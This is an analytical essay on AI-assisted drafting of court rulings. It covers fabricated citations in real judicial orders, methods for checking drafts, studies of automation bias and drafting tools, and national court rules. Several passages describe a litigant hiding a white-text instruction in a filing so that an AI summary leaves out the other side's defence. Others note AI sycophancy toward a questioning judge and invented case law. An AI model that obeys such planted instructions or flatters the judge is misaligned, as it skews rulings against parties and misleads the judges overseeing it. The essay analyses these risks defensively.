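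On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal trial court in New Jersey issued an opinion in a lawsuit over statements by the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later, the defendants' lawyers wrote to him about errors in it. Grassley (2025), the senator who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed them in a letter to Neals. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that their lawyers could not find in the sources it cited, including one that the company had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". It also included quotations that do not appear in the decisions it cited, and it reported that courts had denied motions to dismiss when they had granted them. The defendants were themselves seeking dismissal, so these mistakes made the case law look less favourable to them than it was.

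Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. Replying to the senator's questions, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and that the court had then mistakenly published an early draft before the usual review. He had already banned generative AI from research and drafting, but only orally. He has since put the ban in writing and strengthened the review.

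Grassley complained that the new opinion, issued on 19 August, did not mention the withdrawn one. Neals quotes a footnote that does mention it, but the quoted text says only that the court "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", so readers do not learn what was wrong with it.

On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of the federal trial court in southern Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order pausing a state law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, lists the errors that the federal appeals court later found in the order. It named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, attributed four phrases to the law that are not in it, and relied on declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. It also claimed, without evidence,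 that three colleges had already cancelled programmes because of the law.

The state's lawyers asked for clarification two days later, and Wingate replaced the order the next day. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to synthesise public information from the docket, the court's official list of filings in the case. The complaint on that docket would have shown who the plaintiffs were. Like Neals, he said that an early draft had skipped the normal review. The judges wrote their letters a day apart, and several sentences are almost identical. The letters are good evidence of which tools the staff used, but weaker evidence of how well either office normally reviewed drafts.

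A skipped review does not explain why Wingate's corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a 1974 appeal decision that does not exist. *Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, relayed the news site Mississippi Today's discovery of the citation within ten days of the original order. Wingate's letter, written almost three months later, does not mention the citation.

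In August, Wingate issued a longer-lasting injunction that incorporated the corrected order by reference, according to the appeal opinion quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026). Because the injunction did not repeat the order's text, a person who checked only the citations printed in the injunction could have missed the false case. On 22 October 2026, the appeals court set the injunction aside and sent the case to a different judge. The plaintiffs can still ask for a rehearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026).

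Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently, and staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it. The printing step should catch invented cases, because staff won't find them on Westlaw. It helps catch errors about real cases only if somebody reads the printouts.

### Two orders that came from one party's lawyer

In Georgia, Nimat Shahid asked a court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before notifying her by publication. The court refused. On appeal, she pointed out that two cases cited in its order did not exist. Watkins (2025) wrote for the Georgia Court of Appeals in *Shahid v. Esaam* that the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appeared to have prepared the order. Lynch had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing.

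Her appeal brief didn't respond to the accusation, and 11 of its 15 case citations were fictitious or irrelevant. The appeals court set the order aside but made no finding about "who (or what)" had inserted the false cases, and it could only speculate that AI had written the brief.

The use of AI is less in doubt in the case of Hannah Payne, who was convicted of murder in 2023 and asked for a new trial. The trial judge refused in September 2025, in an order that prosecutor Deborah Leslie had largely prepared. At the Georgia Supreme Court in March 2026, Chief Justice Nels Peterson told Leslie that at least five of the cited cases did not exist. At least five more citations did not support the point they were cited for, including three invented quotations, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Chief justice presses Clayton prosecutor about citing cases that don’t exist* (2026).

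Leslie answered that somebody had revised her order. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026) links to both her 37-page version and the 33-page signed one. Shortening or editing a draft therefore doesn't show that anyone has looked up the cases it cites. Peterson also pointed out that the nonexistent cases had appeared in Leslie's earlier brief against a new trial.

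Leslie later admitted using AI to draft the briefs and the order. The justices had asked her about nine citations. She found twelve more AI-generated citations in her trial briefs that did not support her points, according to the court's opinion, quoted in Law & Crime's *Prosecutor suspended by Georgia Supreme Court for citing fake, AI-generated cases*. Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor* reports that the court ordered a new ruling, which neither side's lawyers may write.

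Leslie called the errors unintentional. Her intent made no difference to the trial judge, since an invented case looks the same whether a lawyer includes it by mistake or on purpose.

### Five kinds of error

A ruling can cite an invented authority, misdescribe a real one, get the facts or parties wrong, omit an argument, or reach an outcome that its reasoning does not support. These errors need different checks, so a draft can pass one check and still be badly wrong.

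The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reproduces Judge Gabriel Gorenstein's narrow definition of invented authority, from a New York federal case about a lawyer's briefs. He counted a citation as fabricated only if nobody could find the case by name, or if the case was not at the location the lawyer cited and had nothing to do with her point. He excluded wrong page numbers and wrong case names, which can be typing errors. He also excluded real cases on the right topic whose holdings the lawyer had "completely mischaracterized", though he thought such mischaracterizations might deserve punishment too.

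That definition makes sense for a court deciding whether to punish someone, but it is too narrow for checking a draft. A misdescribed real case can do more damage than an invented one because a quick search will confirm that the real case exists. The CorMedix opinion contained errors of this kind, where the outcomes of cited cases were stated backwards.

Checking a draft against a legal database won't catch wrong facts or parties either. Anyone who compared Wingate's order with the complaint would have noticed the fictitious plaintiffs. The statements attributed to CorMedix were harder to catch, because someone had to search for the words in the documents that the opinion cited.

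Looking up what a draft cites will not reveal an argument it omits. The National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the appeals court criticised Wingate for taking the plaintiffs' claims as true "with barely a glance at the arguments of the defendants". The opinion also suggests that an "AI agent" may have been responsible for the poor legal analysis. The passage shows how serious the error is, but it does not show that AI caused it, because Wingate has admitted only that a clerk used AI for the first order, and judges overlooked arguments long before they had AI.

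Wingate's corrections also show how a ruling's reasoning can fail to support its outcome. He removed the false facts from his order and kept the result. He had called the mistakes "clerical", meaning that they did not affect the legal reasoning or the outcome. But his order had used the supposed closure of three programmes as evidence of the law's effects, so once he removed that evidence, he had to show that the rest was enough. Two of the three appeal judges objected that he had never explained why the order should stand without the false facts. All three agreed to set the injunction aside.

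Invented authorities are probably less common, relative to omissions, than the published cases suggest. Anyone with a legal database can find an invented case, as reporters did in Mississippi, but finding an omitted argument requires obtaining and reading the parties' filings.

### What error rates can tell a court

In *Shahid*, Judge Watkins noted that the share of false citations in Lynch's brief, 73%, was consistent with the use of a general-purpose language model. He cited a 2024 law review article about a test in which Stanford researchers asked three models more than 200,000 legal questions. The models gave false answers at least 75% of the time when asked about a court's core ruling.

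The two percentages are similar, but they measure different things. The Stanford percentage is the share of questions answered wrongly, whereas the appeals court's is the share of bad citations in one brief, which attracted attention because it was so bad. The similarity is very weak evidence that AI wrote the brief.

The 75% figure is also far too old to describe the tools courts use now. It comes from tests of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, which were not built for legal work and have long since been replaced. Newer models should do better, especially with retrieval. The federal cases show that AI still produced serious errors in 2025, but not how often, because nobody counted the error-free drafts that staff wrote with the same tools.

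An error rate is useful to a court only if the test covered the version of the product the court will use and tasks similar to the court's. The test should also count misdescribed cases separately from invented ones, because retrieval does much more to prevent invented cases than misdescribed ones. If the supplier has published no such figures (Learned Hand had not by May 2026), a court can run the tool on its own closed cases and have clerks count the errors.

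Even a low error rate matters in a long ruling. If a tool misdescribed one citation in fifty, and the errors were independent, a draft with 20 citations would have about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one error. Checking only some of the citations isn't enough. If one of the 20 is wrong and a clerk checks five at random, the clerk will miss it three times out of four.

### How to check a draft

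A check needs five steps, and software can do part of each:

| Step | What software can do | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Open every authority | Look up the citation and retrieve the text | Read the passage and decide whether it supports the point |
| Match every quotation | Search the cited source for the exact words | Check who said them and in what context |
| Trace every factual statement to a page | Compare names, dates and sums with the cited page | Decide whether the page proves the statement |
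| List each party's arguments and find the answer to each | Suggest a list from the filings | Read the filings and complete the list |
| Test the reasoning against the outcome | Recalculate sums and deadlines | Decide whether the reasons justify the result |

A reviewer can match quotations and do most of the checking of authorities and facts with only the cited sources. Listing the arguments requires the full case file. So does the last step, checking the conclusion, because a conclusion can follow from the facts in the draft and still ignore other evidence.

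In a case about a detained immigrant, Hala Jarbou, a federal judge in Michigan, showed how to check a cited authority. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Faults Federal Government Lawyer for Apparent AI Hallucination* (2026), the government had quoted an appeal decision called *Taylor v. Hott*. The court opened the cited page and found a different case, about commercial arbitration. It then searched that appeals court's decisions for the case name, and all federal cases for the quoted words, and found neither. The further searches matter because a wrong page number alone could be a typing error.

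Clerks should check that a cited case exists even when both sides cite it. In a California dispute, the plaintiff's lawyers cited a nonexistent case that their AI-assisted research had produced, and the defendant's lawyer repeated the citation, apparently without using AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Perhaps Due to the Asynchronous Thelma and Louise, Neither Side Requests Sanctions* (2026) reproduces the judge's account. A clerk who relied on the opposing side to object to false cases would have missed this one.

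Software that checks citations may itself use AI. Neals and Wingate both noted this about their own checking tools and said their clerks verify the results. For a simple question, such as whether a case exists, an ordinary database search is safer than asking a language model, because the search either finds the case or doesn't.

The checker should also open the page the draft cites for each factual statement. If a statement has no citation, someone has to find support for it or delete it. Party names are easy to compare with the complaint, and software could have caught the 11 extra plaintiffs in seconds.

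The clerk should list the arguments before reading the draft, so that the draft does not influence the list. The list should include the arguments in each party's latest filings and any raised only at the hearing. The clerk then notes, beside each argument, the paragraph of the draft that answers it. If no paragraph answers an argument, the draft may have missed it, or the court may not need to decide it. If the court does not need to decide it, the ruling should normally explain why.

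If the draft incorporates an earlier order, that order needs checking too. If the draft began as a party's proposed order, software can compare the two texts and highlight whatever the judge has not changed. Those passages need particular care because one side chose the facts and cases in them.

Finally, the court should keep evidence of the check. In the New York case, the lawyer told Gorenstein that she typically checked case names and citations by hand. He concluded that she could not have done so, because a manual check would have exposed the false citations instantly. A printout with the relevant passage marked is better evidence than a description of someone's usual practice, and it lets a second clerk repeat the check.

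### An invented draft with four faults

Suppose a tenant, Farrow, sues her former landlord, Mills, for the return of her deposit. Mills denies the claim and asks for $900 for a damaged floor. The parties, the law and the cases are all invented. A drafting assistant produces this:

> Farrow paid Mills a deposit of $2,400 and left the flat on 31 May 2025. Section 12 of the Tenancy Act gave Mills 30 days to return the deposit or send her a list of damage. He sent a list on 15 July (Exhibit C), which was 15 days late. He must therefore return the deposit. See *Harlan v. Pike* (2011).
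>
> Mills also claims $900 for a damaged floor. This claim fails because he concedes that Farrow left the flat "in perfect order" (Answer, page 2).
>
> In *Osei v. Grant* (2016), the court doubled a tenant's deposit because the landlord missed the deadline. The same applies here. Mills must pay Farrow $4,800.

The clerk first checks the authorities cited in the draft. *Harlan v. Pike* does not appear at the citation given, and a search for the name finds nothing. The clerk then reads section 12, under which a landlord who misses the deadline must return the deposit, so the judge can delete the reference to the case without changing the result.

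*Osei v. Grant* is a real case about a landlord who missed a deadline, so software that checks only whether a case exists would not flag it. The clerk reads it and finds that the court refused to double the deposit because the landlord had not acted in bad faith. The draft states the opposite outcome, and it has no other reason for awarding $4,800 instead of $2,400.

The clerk then searches for "in perfect order" and finds the words on page 3 of Farrow's complaint, where she describes the flat herself, but not in Mills's answer. A tool that searched the whole file would find a match and miss the error, which a search of only the cited page would catch. Mills has conceded nothing, so the judge has to decide from the evidence whether Farrow damaged the floor.

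The dates are correct. Exhibit C is dated 15 July, which is 45 days after Farrow left, so Mills was 15 days late. After these corrections, every citation and quotation would be accurate, and every fact would have a source. The draft would award Farrow $2,400, minus anything the judge allows for the floor.

The draft would still be missing a defence. On page 4 of his answer, Mills says that Farrow accepted $1,000 in August in full settlement of the dispute. If he is right, she has no claim left. None of the draft's citations leads to page 4, so a clerk who opened the answer only to check the quotation on page 2 would miss the defence. The clerk would find the omission by listing Mills's arguments and checking whether the draft responds to each.

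The judge must then decide whether the parties settled. If the evidence shows that they did, the draft reaches the wrong outcome, and correcting individual sentences will not fix it.

### Does AI still save time after checking?

Judges disagree about whether AI saves them time, and few have measured it. Florida judge Christopher Patterson says he saves time by editing AI drafts, while several judges in the National Center for State Courts interviews found that checking AI research took as much time as the AI had saved. Both accounts can be right, because editing a draft and checking research are different tasks.

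An AI draft saves time when the judge has already read the file and decided the case. The judge can then spot a missing argument, and the tool mainly saves typing and arranging. A chronology is also quick to check, but to be sure that a summary of 200 pages leaves out nothing important, the judge has to read all 200.

Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a draft contains 20 citations and 40 factual statements. At four minutes per citation and one minute per fact, checking takes two hours. If the tool saved three hours of writing, the court gains one hour. But if nobody has read the 200 pages of filings, reading them at two minutes a page takes another six hours and 40 minutes. Estimates of the time saved can therefore differ widely depending on whether they include this reading.

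A conscientious judge would have read the filings anyway, so not all of that reading is extra work created by AI. Someone who writes a ruling without AI usually reads the cases and evidence while writing. With an AI draft, the reading has to happen separately, and it is easier to skip because the ruling already looks finished. Some of the time that AI appears to save may therefore come from skipped reading. This could also have contributed to the rise in decisions at Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, so the rise does not show whether the time savings are real.

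A fair test would give similar closed cases to two groups of clerks, one with AI drafts and one without, and require both groups to complete the same five steps. It would record the total time and the number of errors left in each ruling, including omissions.

The total should also include the time others spend on mistakes that get through. In *Payne*, the Georgia Supreme Court complained of having to devote "significant time and resources" to discovering the misconduct and deciding how to respond. In *CorMedix*, the parties waited seven weeks between the first opinion and its replacement. An office that measures only how quickly it produces drafts will miss these costs, because they fall mostly on the parties and on other courts.

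## Does review by a judge catch a slanted draft?

The evidence so far does not show that judges reliably catch slanted AI drafts. Nearly every court policy relies on them to do so, and the 13 American judges in the NCSC interviews all agreed that judges must remain "the deciders". But a judge can make the final decision and still base it on a summary that leaves out the losing side's best argument. Most field studies of algorithmic advice in court tested risk scores rather than drafts, and a large trial of a drafting assistant did not measure whether judges noticed its mistakes.

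### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a judge to accept a false statement in a draft, or to overlook a defence because the draft does not mention it. Anchoring is the influence of an initial figure or view on later judgment, and it can happen without any machine. If a draft awards $4,800, a judge who thinks the sum is too high may still award more than a judge who started from the evidence would.

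*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, measures automation bias and anchoring separately by comparing people's estimates with and without AI. It counts an error as automation bias if the AI's advice introduced it, and counts a shift in estimates towards the AI's figure as anchoring. A court could measure both effects in the same way, but it would need to know what the judge thought before seeing the draft, and a judge who starts with the draft never forms that earlier view.

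Experiments without AI suggest that judges are susceptible to anchoring. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* describes a study of 167 federal magistrate judges in which anchoring, framing and other biases influenced decisions in ways that could produce errors. The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?* describes an experiment in which judges sentenced an imaginary shoplifter after hearing a prosecutor's demand that researchers had told them was random. The article treats the experiment as evidence that even an irrelevant number can influence a judge.

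A real recommendation may have more influence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, cites a 1975 study of bail in which judges claimed to weigh many factors but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Judges know that a prosecutor takes a side, but they have less reason to suspect a summary from the court's own software.

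Martin (2026), in *When AI quietly hijacks legal judgment*, argues that an AI draft is an especially tempting anchor because it looks like something a lawyer would write. This is plausible, but the anchor in the sentencing experiment was a number. A judge might find several pages of reasoning easier to resist than a number, because the judge can see mistakes in the reasoning. The judge might also find it harder to resist, because good prose makes a conclusion seem justified.

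### What judges do with a score

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 bail hearings from a randomised trial of algorithmic advice in Dane County, Wisconsin. At these hearings, a judge decides whether an arrested person can sign a promise to return to court or must deposit money. In about half of the hearings, chosen at random, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, along with a recommendation for or against cash bail.

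The judge's decision matched the recommendation 69.9% of the time when the judge had not seen it and 75.5% when the judge had. The advice therefore had some influence, but it did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following the recommendation every time would have produced more errors than the judge made.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the assessment followed it 70% of the time, but 70% is the rate at which the judge agreed with it without seeing it. Most of the agreement came from the judge and the formula reaching the same answer independently. A court that counts how often judges accept its AI drafts would have the same problem, because a high acceptance rate could mean that the drafts are good or that nobody is checking them.

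Advice had a clearer effect on sentencing in Virginia. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 convictions in which software recommended alternatives to prison for offenders it scored as low-risk. The recommendation increased these offenders' likelihood of avoiding incarceration by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that research on Virginia's system also found that its influence declined over time. They conclude that the studies of risk scores do not suggest that judges rely on the scores too much.

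However, a judge who rejects advice does not necessarily catch an error. Judges in Kentucky ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm when they departed from it and others did worse.

The review excludes drafts, so these results are also weak evidence about them. A judge can overrule a score because he or she knows other things about the case. A slanted summary is harder to overrule because it can replace the information the judge would need to disagree. The Dane County trial included nothing like a judge learning about Brook's defences only from a summary that omits the best one.

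### Judges with a drafting assistant

The most relevant experiment took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that retrieves Pakistani rulings and statutes and can help with drafting. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups: 1,197 received the tool and six 90-minute lectures on using it, 180 received the tool and a general course on law and technology, and 182 took the general course without the tool.

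Districts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases. Where about a fifth of the judges had received the tool and its training, the increase was 6.3%. If those judges alone produced the increase, they must have resolved nearly a third more cases than before. An effect that large makes it important to know whether the quality of the rulings changed.

The trial measured quality in two main ways. One was appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, which did not rise. For the other, the researchers had GPT compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the training. GPT picked the later opinion as better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the tool and its training, against 42% for those without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample and agreed with GPT's choice 71% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

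Neither measure would reliably detect a slanted draft. GPT assessed the clarity, facts and legal reasoning in the opinions themselves, so an opinion that omitted a defence could still score well. Judges had also submitted the opinions through their course, and may have chosen ones they were proud of. A losing party may be unable to afford an appeal, and Mehmood and colleagues did not yet have data on how often higher courts reversed the rulings. The researchers also did not report how often JudgeGPT invented material, according to Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026).

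In nearly 60% of the prompts in the chat logs, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently settled the answer and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, the judge asked the tool to do a substantive part of the job, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order with little input. Review matters most in this last group, because the judge may have no view of their own to compare with the answer.

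Training shifted use away from open-ended legal questions and towards improving text and summarising. The course presented summarising as low-risk, which makes sense if the main danger is invented law. But summarising is one of the riskier tasks if the danger is a manipulated filing, because the tool has to read what a party wrote.

### Law students who check AI output

Debt cases in Los Angeles offer a closer test of review. When a plaintiff there asks for a default judgment, court staff check whether the papers meet the legal requirements. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt-collection cases, so the reviewer is often the only person who might notice a defect.

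In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and asked each to review 12 cases. In half of the reviews, the student had an AI assistant. It recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each requirement and linked its explanation to quotations and tables in the filings, but it did not draft rulings.

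Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about 26% faster. The table shows how often they caught requests that had something wrong with them:

| Problem with the request | Reviews with this problem | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court should refuse it | 11 | 73% | 82% |
| It asks for too much money | 18 | 61% | 94% |
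| The plaintiff must amend it | 44 | 86% | 89% |

In the first and last rows, the difference is a single review, so only the middle row suggests a real improvement in catching defects. Much of the overall gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer valid requests.

Students who used the assistant corrected most of its mistakes. But students without AI tended to do slightly better on the questions it got wrong, so some aided students followed bad advice on points they might have judged correctly alone. Overall, the aided students gained more from good advice than they lost from bad.

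This is encouraging evidence for review, but only for a narrow task. The students had to answer the same fixed questions in every case, including whether the claim was filed in time, so they had to consider the time limit even if the assistant left it out. The mistakes were also accidental, whereas a party who manipulates a filing can choose what the reviewer is likely to miss.

The form of the AI's output may matter too. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 206 participants in which law students received legal complaints with either an AI summary or AI highlighting. Worledge and colleagues report that highlighting cut the time needed by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting also has an advantage when a filing might be manipulated, because a defence that the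 software fails to highlight is still on the page.

Experience with AI errors may also make reviewers more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 Indian law students in which those who had come across fabricated citations said they checked AI output more often. The survey relied on self-reports, and careful students may simply find more fabrications. If experience does teach judges to check, it will teach them to look for errors that somebody eventually discovers, such as invented cases, but not for omitted arguments that nobody points out.

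### When review becomes a formality

The Conselho Nacional de Justiça (CNJ) calls human supervision central but insufficient. It argues that review works only if the reviewer can see which sources the system used, which passages look suspicious and where the system is uncertain. The court also needs logs, controls on the output and a description of how the system should behave. The CNJ warns that without these, review may become a formality, especially where caseloads are heavy.

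Court review can miss serious defects even when no AI is involved. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend about four minutes on a request for default judgment, and a case file averages 55 pages, which leaves less than five seconds a page. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 randomly chosen requests, all of which the court had granted, and found six with defects that should have prevented judgment.

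Judges in Brazil face similar time pressure. The Superior Court of Justice issued about 23,700 decisions per judge in 2025. If only one judge reviewed each decision, and each judge worked 250 eight-hour days on nothing else, they would have about five minutes per decision.

Sources and warnings can help a judge use those five minutes better. In earlier research cited by Worledge and colleagues, people relied too much on AI when it gave free-text explanations, and relied on it less when they could check its answer against evidence. The Los Angeles experiment did not test this, because it compared cited recommendations with no AI, not with uncited recommendations. Links to sources don't show what a summary leaves out, and a judge who finds every link correct may trust a slanted summary more.

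Poor review without AI is also a reason to try AI. An assistant that prompts a hurried attorney to check the time limit could prevent some wrongful judgments, even if the attorney sometimes trusts it too much. For a court with poor review, the relevant comparison is between AI-assisted review and the four-minute review it has now.

### Is an AI draft like a clerk's draft?

Supporters of AI drafting can reply that judges have long signed rulings their clerks drafted. A clerk's draft can anchor a judge too, clerks make mistakes, and some judges presumably sign without reading the whole file. If the public accepts this, it may seem unfair to hold AI drafts to a higher standard.

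But the long history of clerks' drafts does not prove that judges catch the errors in them. Unnoticed errors leave no record, so the practice could have continued for decades whether slanted drafts were common or rare.

A clerk and a model also differ in how they respond to questions about a draft. If a judge asks why a draft ignores the limitation defence, a clerk might explain that Brook withdrew it, or admit to not having read that part of the answer. A model will reply too, but research cited by Worledge and colleagues found that a model's explanation does not necessarily reflect how it reached its output. Because of sycophancy, a model may also agree with the judge when questioned, whether or not the judge is right.

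The parties cannot normally lobby a clerk in secret. If Alder slipped a clerk a private note asking them to leave out Brook's best defence, an honest clerk would report it. The line in white type is the same request, but an AI may simply comply with it. The comparison with a clerk is weakest here, because a judge reviewing a clerk's draft rarely has to wonder whether a party has instructed the clerk.

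After a few months, a judge may also learn that one clerk is careless about dates and another is too impressed by long briefs. A judge's knowledge of a drafting assistant may become outdated overnight if the supplier replaces the model behind it. A flaw in a shared tool can also affect every office that uses it, whereas a careless clerk affects one judge's cases.

In practice, the two kinds of draft overlap. LawSites' *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) quotes one surveyed judge who wrote of their staff, "I am not certain whether they use any type of AI". The faulty rulings by Judges Neals and Wingate began with an intern and a clerk who used AI. A clerk who reads the filings before editing an AI draft can protect the judge, but one who has read only the summary cannot explain what it left out, so questioning that clerk is little better than questioning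 the model.

### Working methods that might help

The simplest precaution is for the judge to write down a provisional view before opening the draft. Two sentences would be enough, naming the likely winner and giving the main reason. If the draft reaches a different result, the judge has to work out why. Judge Rodriguez, who also decides before he has AI draft a ruling, told Minnesota Lawyer (2026) that he does his own preparation and treats the tool as "an extra set of eyes".

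Writing down a first view can work only if the judge forms that view from the filings. A judge who forms it from an AI summary will miss whatever the summary omits. The pathology experiment compares estimates made with and without AI to measure the AI's influence, but it does not show whether writing down a first view reduces that influence.

A judge could also ask the tool to make the best case for each side. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) gave models different roles in a case and found that the roles changed what their summaries included and which side they seemed to favour. A model asked to argue for Brook should therefore be more likely to mention the time limit than one asked for a neutral summary. But the study did not test whether the summaries affected readers' decisions. Alder's hidden line could also suppress the defence in both versions if it is still in the input.

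Reading the key filings in full is the most direct protection against omissions because it does not depend on the tool. In the roofing case, the judge could read the claim, Brook's answer and the latest brief from each side, which would contain the arguments, and use AI to help search the exhibits. A court with five minutes per decision does not have time for this in every case, but it could require it for cases decided without a hearing.

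Random second review can cover the rest. A court would pick some rulings at random and have another person work through the filings without seeing the draft. If 2% of rulings omitted an important argument, a random sample of 100 would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them. Wingate now has a second clerk check every draft, which covers more cases, but the draft can anchor a clerk who starts from it, just as it can anchor the judge.

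The second reviewer will not always be right. When trained assistants independently reviewed the Los Angeles cases, they agreed 88% of the time on the requirement that covers the last payment and the time limit. When the reviewer and the judge disagree, someone should therefore check the filings before counting the disagreement as the judge's error.

None of the experiments described here compared these four methods. The Los Angeles study comes closest to testing a working method, but both groups of students used the same checklist, so it could not measure how much the checklist helped. Worledge and colleagues think the checklist may partly explain why even the students without AI rejected more defective requests than the court had.

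A court could run the missing test on closed cases. It would remove one decisive argument from some drafts, leave others intact, and randomly assign judges to review them with or without a given review method. If half the judges normally notice the omission and the method raises that to 70%, the court would need about 93 judges in each group, each reviewing one altered draft, for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The Pakistani trial recruited more than eight times the total for both groups.

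## What may a judge let AI draft, and must the parties be told?

A judge may usually let AI summarise a case and help write the ruling, provided the judge decides the outcome and is responsible for the text. The rules for judges in Brazil, England and Wales, and the US federal courts all follow roughly this approach. None of them requires a judge to tell the parties that AI helped.

### What the rules say

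Brazil has the most detailed rules, set out in the Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), which covers every Brazilian court except the Supreme Court. Its annex contains the risk classes that the labour court TRT4 applied to its drafting assistant, Galileu.

England and Wales have two documents on judicial use of AI. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's October 2025 guidance applies to judges, their clerks and other support staff. Its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published on 9 October, guides the senior judges and officials who bring AI tools into the courts. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued the statement a few weeks before he was due to become Master of the Rolls, the most senior civil judge.

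A task force circulated interim guidance for the US federal courts on 31 July 2025, eleven days after Judge Wingate issued his faulty order in Mississippi. In a letter to Senator Grassley, Robert Conrad, director of the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025), called the guidance a set of "temporary guideposts" for use while the courts develop permanent policy.

| | Brazil | England and Wales | US federal courts |
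|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding, but the committee that monitors compliance has no disciplinary role | Guidance for judges and staff, plus a policy statement | Temporary suggestions |
| What AI may do | Summarise, find relevant precedents, produce supporting text for rulings | Summarise and do administrative work; pilots include chronologies and document analysis | Tasks that each court may define |
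| What AI may not do | Decide cases autonomously; rank people to judge how plausible their claims or testimony are | Determine outcomes or replace the judge's reasoning; the guidance also advises against legal research and analysis | Take over core judicial functions, such as deciding cases |
| Which tools | Preferably the court's own; private subscriptions if the court offers none | Approved tools only | Locally approved tools, if the court follows the suggestion |
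| Duty to check | The judge must verify and review | The judge must read the underlying documents and approve every output | Users should independently verify all output |
| Duty to tell the parties | None in the ruling, but the court must keep an internal record | No general duty to describe preparatory work | Users should consider whether to disclose, and to whom |
| Manipulation by parties | No mention of hidden instructions | Warning about white text | No mention in Conrad's letter |

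For an individual judge, the difference in legal force between Brazil's resolution and the English guidance is smaller than it looks. The resolution is binding, and the national AI committee can set deadlines for correcting breaches and restrict or bar AI tools available on the market. But the committee's monitoring is not disciplinary, so it must leave any punishment to other bodies. The English guidance often uses the word "must" but sets no penalty of its own.

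If a Brazilian court provides no AI tool, a judge who has completed training may take out a private subscription, but must report its use to the court. The judge may not use a private or external model for high-risk tasks. A judge could therefore ask an outside chatbot to summarise a petition that is not under seal, but could not ask it who should win.

England tightened its approach within a year. The 2025 guidance explained how to use public chatbots more safely, for example by switching off the chat history. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the 2026 statement allows judicial work to be done only with approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no web access. These conditions protect confidential files but do little to protect a draft from hidden instructions, because the tool still reads whatever the parties have filed.

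England is also the only one of the three to warn judges expressly about hidden text. Hogan Lovells' *Judicial AI guidance updated* confirms that the warning was new in October 2025. The guidance stresses the judge's personal responsibility, but that does not help a judge see text hidden in white type. The duty to read the underlying documents is more useful. In the invented roofing case, Alder's hidden line could remove Brook's limitation defence from a summary, but a judge who read Brook's answer would still find the defence there.

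Brazil's resolution comes closest to addressing manipulation by litigants when it requires high-risk tools to keep automatic logs, where technically possible, that can reveal malicious use. But it classes most summarising tools as low-risk, even though they process more of the parties' writing than almost any other court AI. The CNJ's technical note of June 2026 fills much of this gap by recommending defences against prompt injection.

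### States, regional bodies and a stricter court

American state courts make their own rules. California Courts (2025) published a model policy in April 2025 that courts may adapt or ignore. It covers court staff whenever they use generative AI, but covers judges only for tasks outside their adjudicative role. A court may also ban generative AI altogether.

If a court adopts the model policy, the policy covers a court attorney who asks an AI tool for a research memo on a pending motion, but not a judge who enters the same request. Excluding adjudication presumably protects judicial independence, but it also exempts the work that affects the parties most.

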